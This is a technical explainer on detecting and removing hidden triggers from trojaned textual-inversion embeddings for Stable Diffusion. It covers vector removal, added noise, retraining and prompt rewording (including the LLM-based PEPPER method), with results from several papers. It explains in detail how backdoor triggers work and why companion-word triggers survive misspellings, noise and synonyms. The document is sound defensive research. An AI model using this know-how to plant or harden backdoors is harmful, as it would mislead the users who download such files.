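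The repair fails under both readings. Under the first, the trigger still works but the theme is lost. Under the second, the trigger weakens, but the user still gets no tower, whether burning or not. Even with the trigger in the prompt, likeness to the theme stayed between 0.51 and 0.56, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary embedding.

### Changing single numbers instead of whole vectors

Setting some of a vector's 768 numbers to zero is one finer alternative to deleting the whole vector. This could also be done with a single-vector embedding. Nobody seems to have published a test of it on textual-inversion embeddings, trojaned or not.

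There isn't much reason to expect a few numbers to hold the trigger. The text encoder's first layer mixes all the numbers of a vector together, so training has no incentive to keep the theme in some and the trigger in others. Zeroing a handful also changes very little. If the numbers are of similar size, setting $k$ out of $d$ to zero gives a new vector $v'$ with

$$\cos(v,v')=\sqrt{1-\frac{k}{d}}$$

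Zeroing 77 of a vector's 768 numbers leaves it with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the original. Zeroing one number at a time would probably make no visible difference to the pictures, and zeroing enough numbers at random to change them visibly would in effect add noise.

The closest published experiment tested a hidden watermark rather than a trigger. *Catch You Everything Everywhere* (2023) describes how to hide a watermark in an embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so that a decoder can read an eight-bit code from the pictures and trace who downloaded the file. The researchers tried to damage the watermark by altering the vectors. They multiplied every number by 0.25 in one test, and in another they smoothed each vector by replacing every number with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours on either side.

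| Change to the embedding | All eight bits read correctly | Wrong bits | Likeness to clean embedding's pictures | Fit to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 0.3% | 79.73 | 24.78 |
| Multiplied by 0.25 | 26.6% | 16.2% | 78.42 | 27.06 |
| Smoothed | 34.1% | 13.7% | 77.78 | 27.81 |

The last two columns are CLIP scores multiplied by 100. The pictures lose no more than two points of likeness. The watermark's success rate drops sharply, but this overstates the damage because one wrong bit out of eight counts as a failure. After rescaling, the decoder still reads about 84% of the bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

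A companion-word trigger may also survive changes that would garble a watermark's code. The watermark depends on faint details in every picture, which slight changes can blur, whereas the trigger swaps one subject for another. Shrinking a vector could even help the trigger by giving the trigger word more influence. The small loss of likeness may not carry over to other models either, since Kim and colleagues saw a much larger loss on Stable Diffusion XL. Rescaling and smoothing are quick enough to try on a copy, but the watermark results are a weak reason to expect them to work on a trigger.

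### When removal is worth trying

Removal makes sense only for an embedding that has at least two vectors, is hard to replace, and has a trigger that the user has already found. Without a known trigger there is no way to tell whether a cut has helped, and the theme will probably suffer anyway. For a file with two or three vectors, trying every single cut takes a few minutes:

1. Save each cut version as a separate copy, and keep the original.
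2. Generate pictures from several clean prompts with the original and with each copy, using the same seeds. Compare their likeness to the theme, and discard any copy that has clearly lost it. To find the floor for this score, compare the theme with pictures of an unrelated subject.
3. If a copy passes, run the triggered prompt at least 30 times and measure likeness to the target, using pictures that the original produced when its trigger fired. Look at the pictures too, since a distorted teapot may score lower than a perfect one.
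4. Check the fit to the text last, on both clean and triggered prompts.

Based on the published figures, most copies will fail at the second step. A copy that passes all four steps still needs testing with synonyms of the trigger and any other triggers the user has found, because removing vectors may disable one trigger but leave another working.

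## Adding noise to the embedding or retraining it

Adding noise and retraining both keep every word vector in the file and change the numbers inside it, so they also work on an embedding that has only one vector. To add noise, the user draws a random number for each number in the vector $v$ and adds the two together:

$$v'=v+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma I)$$

The random numbers added to the embedding follow a bell curve centred on zero, and $\sigma$ sets how widely they spread. The user hopes that the trigger depends on more precise values than the theme does, so that the noise disrupts the trigger first. Retraining continues the original training with clean pictures, in the hope that this will remove the trigger.

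### The noise test

Wu and colleagues added noise with $\sigma$ from 0.4 to 1.2 to a trojaned embedding. Between 0.4 and 0.8, pictures from clean prompts gradually came to look less like the theme, but pictures from triggered prompts lost their likeness to the target faster and began to look slightly more like the theme. The protection success rate (PSR) fell to its lowest value, about 93%. Near $\sigma = 1.0$ the theme suddenly collapsed, and PSR rose again. The researchers conclude that the trigger is robust to noise.

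The paper doesn't report the theme, the trigger, the base model or the number of random draws behind each result for this test. It also gives no text scores, so the loss of editability is unknown. The 2023 preprint by Wu and colleagues describes the same test with the same minimum, so it doesn't count as a second result.

PSR fell by only a few percentage points, though the researchers describe the fall as a "plummet". Even when PSR was lowest, only about 7% of the pictures from triggered prompts matched the prompt. With ordinary Eiffel Tower embeddings and no noise, 75% matched on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 97% on the original latent diffusion model (LDM).

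### Why the success rate falls and then rises

A picture of a burning tower requires both that the trigger doesn't fire and that the embedding can still draw the tower in flames. If $F$ is the share of pictures in which the trigger fires, and $R$ is the share of the remaining pictures that match the prompt, then

$$\text{PSR}=1-(1-F)\,R$$

The PSR curve is U-shaped because noise lowers both $F$ and $R$. At first the fall in $F$ matters more, so a few burning towers appear and PSR drops. Once the noise has ruined the theme, $R$ is close to zero and PSR rises back towards 100%, even if the trigger no longer fires at all.

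The lowest PSR could result from very different situations. If the trigger fires in 90% of the pictures and 70% of the rest match the prompt, PSR is 93%. It is also 93% if the trigger fires in only 30% of the pictures and 10% of the rest match. In the first case the noise has barely affected the trigger, while in the second it has mostly disabled the trigger but also left the embedding nearly useless with that prompt.

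The first case seems closer to the truth. The theme collapsed only near 1.0, so at 0.8 the embedding could probably still produce a recognisable tower. If the trigger had mostly stopped firing by then, the triggered pictures should have looked much more like the theme, but their similarity to it rose only slightly. This is an inference from average scores, and counting the pictures that showed the target would have settled the question.

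The test is discouraging for users seeking a usable noise level. Noise above 1.0 destroys the theme. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the theme is already deteriorating and nearly every triggered picture is still wrong. Wu and colleagues didn't test values below 0.4, but weaker noise should do less damage to both the trigger and the theme.

The result is slightly better for someone who only wants the target image to disappear and doesn't need the burning tower. The hidden picture looked less like the target, but if the target is obscene, the distorted version may be too.

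### How large the noise is

A value such as 0.4 sounds small, but the noise changes every number in the vector, and the changes add up. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each random number and the vector has $d$ numbers, the expected length of the noise is approximately

$$\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\approx\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

For 1,280 numbers and $\sigma=0.4$, this is about 14.3. If $\sigma$ is the variance instead, the length is $\sqrt{\sigma d}$, or about 22.6.

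Wu and colleagues don't make clear whether $\sigma$ is the variance or the standard deviation. Read literally, $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma I)$ makes it the variance. But they call $\sigma$ the "variation", a word they use elsewhere for a quantity that works as a standard deviation. Anyone repeating the test would have to try both.

The effect of the noise also depends on the length of the vector. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to any given vector, so for a vector of length $m$ and noise of length $n$,

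$$\cos(v,v')\approx\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

The table applies this to a vector of 1,280 numbers and length 20:

| $\sigma$ | Noise length if $\sigma$ is a standard deviation | Cosine similarity to original | Noise length if $\sigma$ is a variance | Cosine similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14.3 | 0.81 | 22.6 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 28.6 | 0.57 | 32.0 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 35.8 | 0.49 | 35.8 | 0.49 |
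| 1.2 | 42.9 | 0.42 | 39.2 | 0.45 |

The length of 20 is only an example, based on the findings of Kim and colleagues, who worked mainly with Stable Diffusion XL. Judging by the 1,280 numbers, the noise test appears to have used LDM, which has a different text encoder. Neither version of Wu and colleagues' paper gives the length of its vectors.

The vector in the noise test was probably long, though. If its length had been only 0.4, noise of length 14.3 would have reduced its cosine similarity to the original to about 0.03, making it practically random. The theme would have vanished at the weakest setting instead of near 1.0.

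Noise destroys the meaning of ordinary words much more easily, because their vectors are short. When Wu and colleagues added noise to the trigger word's own vector, the word had lost its meaning by about $\sigma=0.06$, so for a downloader, adding noise is no better than leaving the word out of the prompt. If $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, noise at that setting in a CLIP dictionary with 768 numbers per word would have a length of about 1.7, roughly four times that of a typical word vector.

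### Choosing a comparable setting for another model

The same $\sigma$ can therefore be mild for one embedding and fatal for another. A fairer comparison uses the ratio of noise length to vector length, $r=n/m$. To get a chosen ratio, the user measures the vector and sets the standard deviation to

$$\sigma=\frac{r\,\lVert v\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The weakest noise in the table has a ratio of about 0.72 if $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a vector of 768 numbers with a length of 20 needs a $\sigma$ of about 0.52 to reach that ratio. An embedding trained with Kim and colleagues' method might be only 0.4 long and would need a $\sigma$ of about 0.01.

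The ratio is a sensible starting point, but equal ratios don't guarantee equal results. Although they turn the vector by about the same angle, another text encoder may respond differently to that rotation, and another embedding's trigger may be easier or harder to disable.

Noise also makes the vector longer. In the example above, the length grows from 20 to about 25 at $\sigma=0.4$ and to about 41 at $\sigma=1$. Long vectors tend to weaken the effect of the rest of the prompt. When Kim and colleagues trained vectors at a fixed length of 5 instead of the dictionary average, the prompt-following score fell from 0.522 to 0.373. Shrinking the noisy vector back to its original length therefore seems sensible, since this keeps its new direction. Wu and colleagues don't mention doing this, so it is unclear how much of the damage in their test came from the added length.

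### Trying several random draws

Random noise is spread evenly over all directions. It typically moves the embedding only about $\sigma$ along any one of them, but its total length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is nearly 36 times as large for an embedding of 1,280 numbers. If the trigger depends on a few particular directions, almost all of the noise is in other directions.

Different draws of noise at the same setting have almost the same length, but one may weaken the trigger more than another. A user who knows the trigger can therefore make perhaps 20 noisy copies and test each with ten clean and ten triggered prompts. At two seconds a picture, that takes about 13 minutes.

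The best of 20 copies may have scored well by luck, so it needs a second test with new seeds and at least 30 triggered pictures. If the target still appears and the theme has already started to degrade, there is little point in adding more noise.

### Retraining on the embedding's own pictures

Retraining can change the vector in a chosen direction, but the result depends on the training pictures. A downloader usually doesn't have the maker's originals, so Wu and colleagues tested continuing to train the embedding on pictures the user generates with a plain prompt such as "a photo of S\*". None of these pictures should contain the target, because the prompt doesn't contain the trigger.

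The retraining had little effect on the trigger. The researchers suggest that this is because the embedding already produces pictures that match what it is being trained to produce. The loss and its gradient are therefore small, and the vector barely moves.

This can happen even when the loss isn't small. A diffusion model can never predict random noise perfectly, so some error always remains, but changing the vector would do little to reduce that error on pictures generated from the same vector.

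Real pictures of the theme might work slightly better. Suppose the maker has trained the embedding with one trigger until the combined loss $L_{theme}+\lambda L_{trigger}$ is at a minimum. The two gradients then cancel out:

$$\nabla L_{theme}=-\lambda\,\nabla L_{trigger}$$

Now suppose the user takes one small step of size $\eta$ that lowers only the theme loss on the original pictures. To a first approximation, the trigger loss changes by

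$$\Delta L_{trigger}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{trigger}\cdot\nabla L_{theme}=\eta\lambda\,\lVert\nabla L_{trigger}\rVert^2$$

This is never negative, so the step either weakens the trigger or leaves it unchanged. The effect could still be tiny. If one vector can satisfy both the theme and the trigger almost perfectly, both gradients are close to zero and retraining barely changes the vector. Retraining on the embedding's own pictures removes even this small effect, so they are a particularly poor choice of training data.

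The small-gradient explanation also depends on the optimiser. Kim and colleagues describe AdamW as the default for methods like textual inversion. AdamW rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients don't necessarily mean small steps. But steps with no consistent direction mostly cancel out. At the learning rate of 0.005 that Wu and colleagues used on LDM, 1,400 steps in random directions would shift each number in the embedding by roughly $0.005\sqrt{1400}\approx0.19$. That is less than half of the weakest setting in the noise test, if $\sigma$ there is a standard deviation. Wu and colleagues don't say which optimiser they used, so this is only a rough comparison.

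The published curve ends at about 1,400 steps. According to its caption, the retraining used the same maximum number of steps as the original training, but the main runs on LDM lasted 10,000. Longer retraining might have a larger effect. The test also didn't measure how closely images from clean prompts match the theme, so it doesn't show whether retraining damaged the embedding. Repeated training on generated pictures could exaggerate their flaws, such as a slightly wrong tower shape.

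### Retraining against a known trigger

A user who has found the trigger could retrain the embedding with the same two-term loss that planted the trigger, replacing the target pictures with new ones. The theme term stays the same, and the trigger term pairs "a photo of S\* on fire" with pictures of a burning tower. The embedding currently produces a teapot for that prompt, so the error and the gradient are large.

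The user could generate the replacement pictures with the base model, using an ordinary noun such as "tower" in place of S\*. These pictures wouldn't show the exact theme, so training on them might pull the embedding towards towers in general. Alternatively, the user could pair the triggered prompt with clean pictures of the theme. The model would then probably draw an intact tower even when the prompt includes fire, which removes the hidden picture but makes the embedding somewhat less editable.

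Neither version of Wu and colleagues' paper tests corrective retraining.

This kind of repair deals only with triggers that the user knows about, so any unrelated trigger could survive. It would make sense to include synonyms in the training prompts, since "burning" might still produce the teapot after the user has corrected "on fire". The training should also include clean prompts, or the embedding may lose its theme while it learns the correction.

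### Training a fresh embedding from the old one

The most promising form of retraining may be to replace the downloaded vector with a new one. The user generates clean pictures with the old vector, checks them by eye, and trains the new one on the best of them, starting from an ordinary word such as "tower". Retraining the old vector would start at a point where the trigger already works, and the training would do little to move it away. The new vector starts elsewhere, and nothing in its training pictures would teach it to produce a teapot.

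Retraining should remove both known and unknown triggers, as long as none of the training pictures shows a trigger's target. It would also remove a protective trigger, such as one that blocks nude pictures of a real person. If the download page or the test pictures suggest that the trigger is protective, it is better to leave it in place or choose another file.

Wu and colleagues assume that a downloader lacks either the theme pictures or the skill to train a new embedding. Their retraining test gives the downloader both, so they could also have tested training a new one from scratch, but they don't report doing so. There is a strong argument that this would remove the trigger, but the loss of quality is unknown. A new embedding can't recover details that the old one got wrong, and it may add its own errors. For a public subject such as the Eiffel Tower, real photographs avoid this problem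 and make the downloaded file unnecessary.

The training itself is affordable for someone with a suitable graphics card. Kim and colleagues needed about seven minutes per subject for Stable Diffusion XL on an Nvidia A6000, a professional card. They also compared several training methods on that model, using real pictures and no triggers:

| Training method | Likeness to subject | Prompt following |
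|---|---|---|
| Ordinary textual inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 |
| CrossInit | 0.545 | 0.464 |
| Directional textual inversion | 0.450 | 0.522 |

Directional textual inversion is Kim and colleagues' fixed-length method. CrossInit starts from the text encoder's output for an ordinary word and adds a penalty term to the loss. CrossInit looks like the best compromise for a replacement embedding, because it follows prompts much better than ordinary textual inversion and scores only 0.016 lower on likeness to the subject. This advantage may not carry over to other base models. On SANA 1.5, which has a different kind of text encoder, CrossInit scored well below ordinary textual inversion on likeness.

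## Rewording the prompt instead of changing the embedding

Adding noise and retraining put the theme at risk because they change the numbers in the file, whereas rewording the prompt leaves the file unchanged. The user or a program edits the prompt before it reaches the text encoder, so that it describes the same picture without the trigger. This works very well against name triggers, but the evidence suggests that small wording changes will usually fail against companion-word triggers.

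### Random changes to letters and words

Chew and colleagues proposed a simple version in 2024. Their program takes the user's prompt and makes up to three kinds of change, in this order:

1. It replaces look-alike characters. A dictionary maps letters from other alphabets to the English letters they resemble.
2. It swaps some words for synonyms or translates them, so that "white cat" can become "white gato".
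3. It makes small random spelling changes, such as deleting or inserting a letter, so that "beautiful car" becomes "beautful car".

The settings control how many words the program changes and how much a new word may differ in meaning from the original. Common words such as "a" and "of" stay as they are.

The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For textual inversion, they trained two name triggers on four photographs of a Chow Chow. They also tested VillanDiffusion, which changes the denoising network:

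| Attack | Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, reworded | FID, no defence | FID, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 37.97 | 31.13 |
| Textual inversion | "[V]" | 100% | 0% | 41.85 | 31.07 |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% | 28.92 | 22.73 |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100% | 30% | 38.67 | 26.12 |

For the two textual-inversion triggers, the program used only look-alike replacement and random spelling changes. Neither trigger contains a foreign letter, so the effect must have come from the spelling changes. The test therefore doesn't show whether synonyms or translations would work. Chew and colleagues also chose separate settings for each attack and left the search for a single set to future work, but a real user wouldn't know which attack to prepare for.

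The captions used to compute FID contain no trigger, so the scores measure how the program affects pictures from ordinary prompts. There is no obvious reason why misspelled captions should improve the pictures, and part of the drop in FID may be noise. The two undefended embeddings should score about the same on these captions, but they differ by nearly four points.

The same program did more damage in a later test, when Chew and colleagues ran it in *PEPPER* against EvilEdit, an attack that edits the cross-attention weights, with the trigger "mb pen". FID rose from 12.05 without a defence to 85.11, and CLIP still detected the target in 63% of the images. The researchers suspect that some spelling changes turned one word into another, such as "pen" into "pan" or "cat" into "car".

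### Why one wrong letter disables a name trigger

Chew and colleagues explain their result with a two-dimensional plot of word vectors. Before the attack, "beautiful car" lies near variants such as "beautiful automobile". Training moves it next to "chow chow", while the variants stay where they were. Replacing the trigger with one of these variants therefore makes the prompt refer to cars again.

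A simpler explanation is that "beautful car" is not the embedding's name, so the tokenizer splits it into ordinary pieces and the learned vector never reaches the encoder. Huang and colleagues likewise say that in their attack, nothing in the conditioning code can produce the wrong subject unless the prompt contains the name. If this is right, any change that breaks the match should work, however close the new wording is to the old.

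This is also the main limit of the method. An embedding called "[V]" and trained on photographs of a Chow Chow is hardly a trojan, because its name doesn't suggest a different subject and someone could honestly publish the same file as a Chow Chow embedding. The fall from 100% to 0% for "[V]" therefore also shows how thoroughly the program removes a subject that the user wants. If the program misspells the placeholder of an Eiffel Tower embedding, the tower disappears from the picture.

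The user could tell the program to leave the placeholder alone, but if the placeholder is the trigger, the trigger would remain. Random misspelling is useful only when someone types an embedding's name without meaning to use the embedding. Renaming the file prevents most such accidents without adding spelling mistakes to other prompts.

### Rewriting the prompt with a language model

PEPPER, published in November 2025, replaces random changes with a rewrite by OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. It instructs GPT-4.1 to write a slightly longer caption whose words differ in meaning from the original but produce a similar picture, and to add a few unobtrusive details. "Latte coffee" becomes a "creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage", and "A photo of beautiful car" becomes a 25-word description of a metallic chariot parked on a city street.

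Chew and colleagues chose this approach because some triggers also affect words with similar meanings. After an EvilEdit attack tied "beautiful cat" to a zebra, "pretty neko" also produced a zebra. With the EvilEdit trigger "mb pen", random synonym replacement left the attack success rate at 100%, even at the highest setting. Asking a language model for a plain paraphrase left it at 99% to 100%, while PEPPER reduced it to 1% or less.

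The researchers also compared PEPPER with T2IShield and UFID on the two textual-inversion triggers. The short prompts were of the form "a photo of" followed by the trigger, while the long ones used 100 captions from a standard dataset, COCO. Each cell gives the attack success rate according to CLIP, then according to GPT-4o:

| Prompt and trigger | No defence | T2IShield | UFID | PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
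| Short, "beautiful car" | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 82% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Short, "[V]" | 100% / 100% | 93% / 38% | 82% / 2% | 1% / 1% |
| Long, "beautiful car" | 30% / 42% | 40% / 48% | 33% / 37% | 0% / 0% |
| Long, "[V]" | 21% / 42% | 34% / 53% | 23% / 21% | 0% / 0% |

PEPPER does best in every row but one, and that exception depends on GPT-4o's doubtful evaluation of UFID with short prompts. T2IShield doesn't help with long prompts, where its rates are higher than with no defence. If each caption produced one image, a rate of 30% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the increases for "beautiful car" could be due to chance.

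T2IShield and UFID also did badly in a separate test on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that the two versions of T2IShield detected 36% and 28% of triggered prompts from the personalisation attack, and UFID detected 28.5%. They don't make clear whether the attack used textual inversion or DreamBooth, though its 74.5% success rate looks more like DreamBooth.

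The comparison is a little unfair to the two detectors, because name triggers are easy for PEPPER to disable. Its instruction is to use different words, so "beautiful car" is unlikely to remain in the caption, and by the argument above any replacement would have disabled the trigger. The visually similar wording helps preserve the picture but probably isn't what disables the trigger, so a plain paraphrase that avoids the name might work equally well. Chew and colleagues can't rule this out, because they tested plain paraphrases only on EvilEdit.

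PEPPER was much less successful against the VillanDiffusion trigger "latte coffee". CLIP still detected the target in 81% of images from long prompts and in all images from short ones. The denoising network changed by that attack apparently also responds to descriptions of a milky drink.

PEPPER also works with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model that users can run themselves, so a home user would not have to send prompts to a company. When Qwen3-8B reworded the prompts, CLIP detected the target in 9% of images for "beautiful car" and 5% for "[V]", while GPT-4o detected it in 1% and 0%.

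### What rewriting costs

For the two textual-inversion triggers, PEPPER raised FID from about 23 to 32 on long prompts. On short prompts, FID rose from 13.39 to 33.54 for "beautiful car" and from 12.00 to 36.33 for "[V]". T2IShield raised FID less on long prompts, to about 24, but it left the trigger working.

Harmless differences in style may account for much of the increase on short prompts, but some rewrites also change the subject. A caption about a high stone tower with windows became one about a "tall granite pillar with arched glass openings". FID doesn't measure whether a user would accept the pillar, and the researchers' human raters judged only whether the attacker's target was present.

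The placeholder is a more serious problem. A language model with no information about what the placeholder stands for can drop it or give it the wrong meaning, and the wanted theme is lost either way. One test caption described a bathroom sink with a large mirror and ended in "[V]". The rewrite mentions a washbasin and a glass panel but omits "[V]". In another example, "a photo of sks" became a description of sporting rifles, presumably because SKS is also the name of a rifle.

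A user could avoid this by hiding the placeholder from the language model:

1. Replace S\* with an ordinary noun, such as "tower".
2. Ask the language model to rewrite the rest of the sentence and keep that noun.
3. Put S\* back in place of the noun.

Rewording the prompt leaves the embedding in it, so it can't help with a name trigger. It might help with companion-word triggers, but the *PEPPER* experiments don't test this.

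### Longer prompts

Without any defence, the textual-inversion triggers fired in every image from a short prompt. With long prompts, the rate fell to between 21% and 42%, depending on the trigger and the judge. EvilEdit's rate fell from 100% to 5% or less, but the rate for VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee" stayed close to 100%.

Chew and colleagues offer an explanation based on cross-attention. For each region $i$ of the picture, the attention weights $A_{i,j}$ over the $M$ positions of the prompt add up to 1:

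$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}A_{i,j}=1$$

If all $M$ positions received the same weight, each would get $1/M$. A trigger would then get a quarter of the attention in a four-token prompt and a twentieth in a 20-token prompt.

This is only a rough guide. Attention is rarely equal across tokens, and Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to a fixed number of positions, so $M$ doesn't grow with the prompt. The researchers allow for this by referring to the number of "effective" competing tokens, which they don't measure.

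The structure of the long prompts may explain part of the drop. In the published examples, the trigger comes at the end of an unrelated caption, as in "Man in a park taking a picture with his phone. beautiful car". Even a clean model could easily leave out the car. *PEPPER* doesn't report how often a clean model draws the car from the same caption, which would be a useful control. A name trigger in the middle of a long, coherent sentence might fire more often.

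A long prompt does not protect reliably, since a trigger that fires in 21% of images has about a 91% chance of appearing at least once in ten images. The drop in firing rate matters more for testing, because a tester using a long prompt could miss a trigger that always fires in a short one. Short prompts are therefore better for testing a new embedding.

It is unknown whether long prompts also weaken companion-word triggers. Extra words could dilute the effect of S\* and the trigger word together, and the theme would then fade as well.

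### Misspelling a companion word

With a companion-word trigger, the user can keep the placeholder intact and alter only the other word. Wu and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with misspelled trigger words. They had trained the embeddings only on the correct spellings:

| Trained trigger | Word in the prompt | Similarity of the two words | Likeness to theme | Likeness to target | PSR |
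|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Fyre | 0.896 | 0.583 | 0.703 | 94% |
| Fire | Frre | 0.922 | 0.581 | 0.700 | 95% |
| Naked | Nasked | 0.870 | 0.513 | 0.745 | 92% |
| Naked | Neked | 0.874 | 0.520 | 0.751 | 93% |
| Jail | Jeil | 0.889 | 0.565 | 0.780 | 94% |
| Jail | Jayl | 0.896 | 0.544 | 0.775 | 93% |
| Prison | Preson | 0.888 | 0.569 | 0.700 | 92% |
| Prison | Pprison | 0.905 | 0.555 | 0.679 | 89% |

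The protection success rate alone is weak evidence here. A prompt containing "frre" might fail to produce flames with any embedding, and Wu and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary embedding on the same misspelled prompts. But likeness to the target was between 0.68 and 0.78, well above the level of about 0.5 for ordinary embeddings and roughly the same as for correctly spelled triggers. The hidden picture evidently still appeared in most cases.

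The researchers suggest that the tokenizer corrects such typing errors, but they also report that it splits the misspelled words differently from the originals. CLIP's tokenizer doesn't correct spelling. Their other explanation, that the text encoder gives the misspelled word a meaning close to that of the original, is more convincing. CLIP learned from web captions, which presumably contain many spelling mistakes.

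Synonyms can also set off a companion-word trigger, so a program that replaces words with synonyms or misspells them is a poor defence. Translation may fail for the same reason if the encoder represents the foreign word similarly to the original, though Wu and colleagues don't test this. In their tests, substitute words found through a dedicated search also failed to produce usable pictures of the theme with the requested change.

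### Why misspelling has opposite effects

One wrong letter stops a name trigger completely but hardly affects a companion-word trigger. Both results follow from how the misspelling changes the conditioning code, the text encoder's output for the whole prompt.

Let $c$ be the code for the original prompt and $c'$ the code for the altered one. The denoising network multiplies each by a fixed matrix $W_K$ to get the keys $K$ and $K'$ for cross-attention, so

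$$\lVert K-K'\rVert_F\le\lVert c-c'\rVert_F\,\lVert W_K\rVert_F$$

The same holds for the values, with a different matrix. If the two codes are close, the network receives nearly the same information and will usually generate a similar image.

Changing "beautiful car" to "beautful car" replaces the learned vector, which represents a dog, with ordinary vectors for a misspelled car, so the two prompts' codes are far apart even though the text differs by one letter. Changing "S\* on fire" to "S\* on fyre" keeps the learned vector and slightly alters the word beside it, so the codes stay close and the teapot still appears.

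Chen and colleagues use a similar inequality to explain why triggers based on meaning survive rewording. They placed such a trigger in the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, and it had a 100% attack success rate on 100 new prompts that expressed the same idea in other words. Prompts with only part of the meaning set it off much less often, but the researchers had also trained the model to ignore such prompts. Unrelated prompts never set it off. The text encoder treats similar prompts alike whether the trigger is in the weights or in an embedding.

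A rewording would therefore have to be far enough from a companion word to avoid the trigger while still describing what the user wants. If the hidden trigger were "birthday", "birthdy" would probably set it off, but a description of a cake with candles and balloons might not. PEPPER looks for this kind of wording, so it is more likely to work than synonyms or spelling changes. However, Wu and colleagues point out that the more roundabout a phrase becomes, the less likely it is to produce the intended picture.

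The detail PEPPER adds to a prompt could also activate a trigger. A five-word prompt may contain no trigger, but adding 20 words creates 20 more chances to include a hidden companion word. The rewritten captions in the published examples often mention sunlight, streets or glass, and any of these could be the trigger in some embedding. For a file with an unknown companion-word trigger, a short, plain prompt may be safer than a rewritten one.

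Replacing words can also reveal a trigger. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* describes a detector that locates an unknown trigger in a suspicious prompt by replacing words with ones that carry little meaning. A user searching by hand can likewise replace each suspect word with a bland one such as "thing" instead of deleting it. Unlike a synonym, a bland word is probably too far from "fire" to keep the trigger active.
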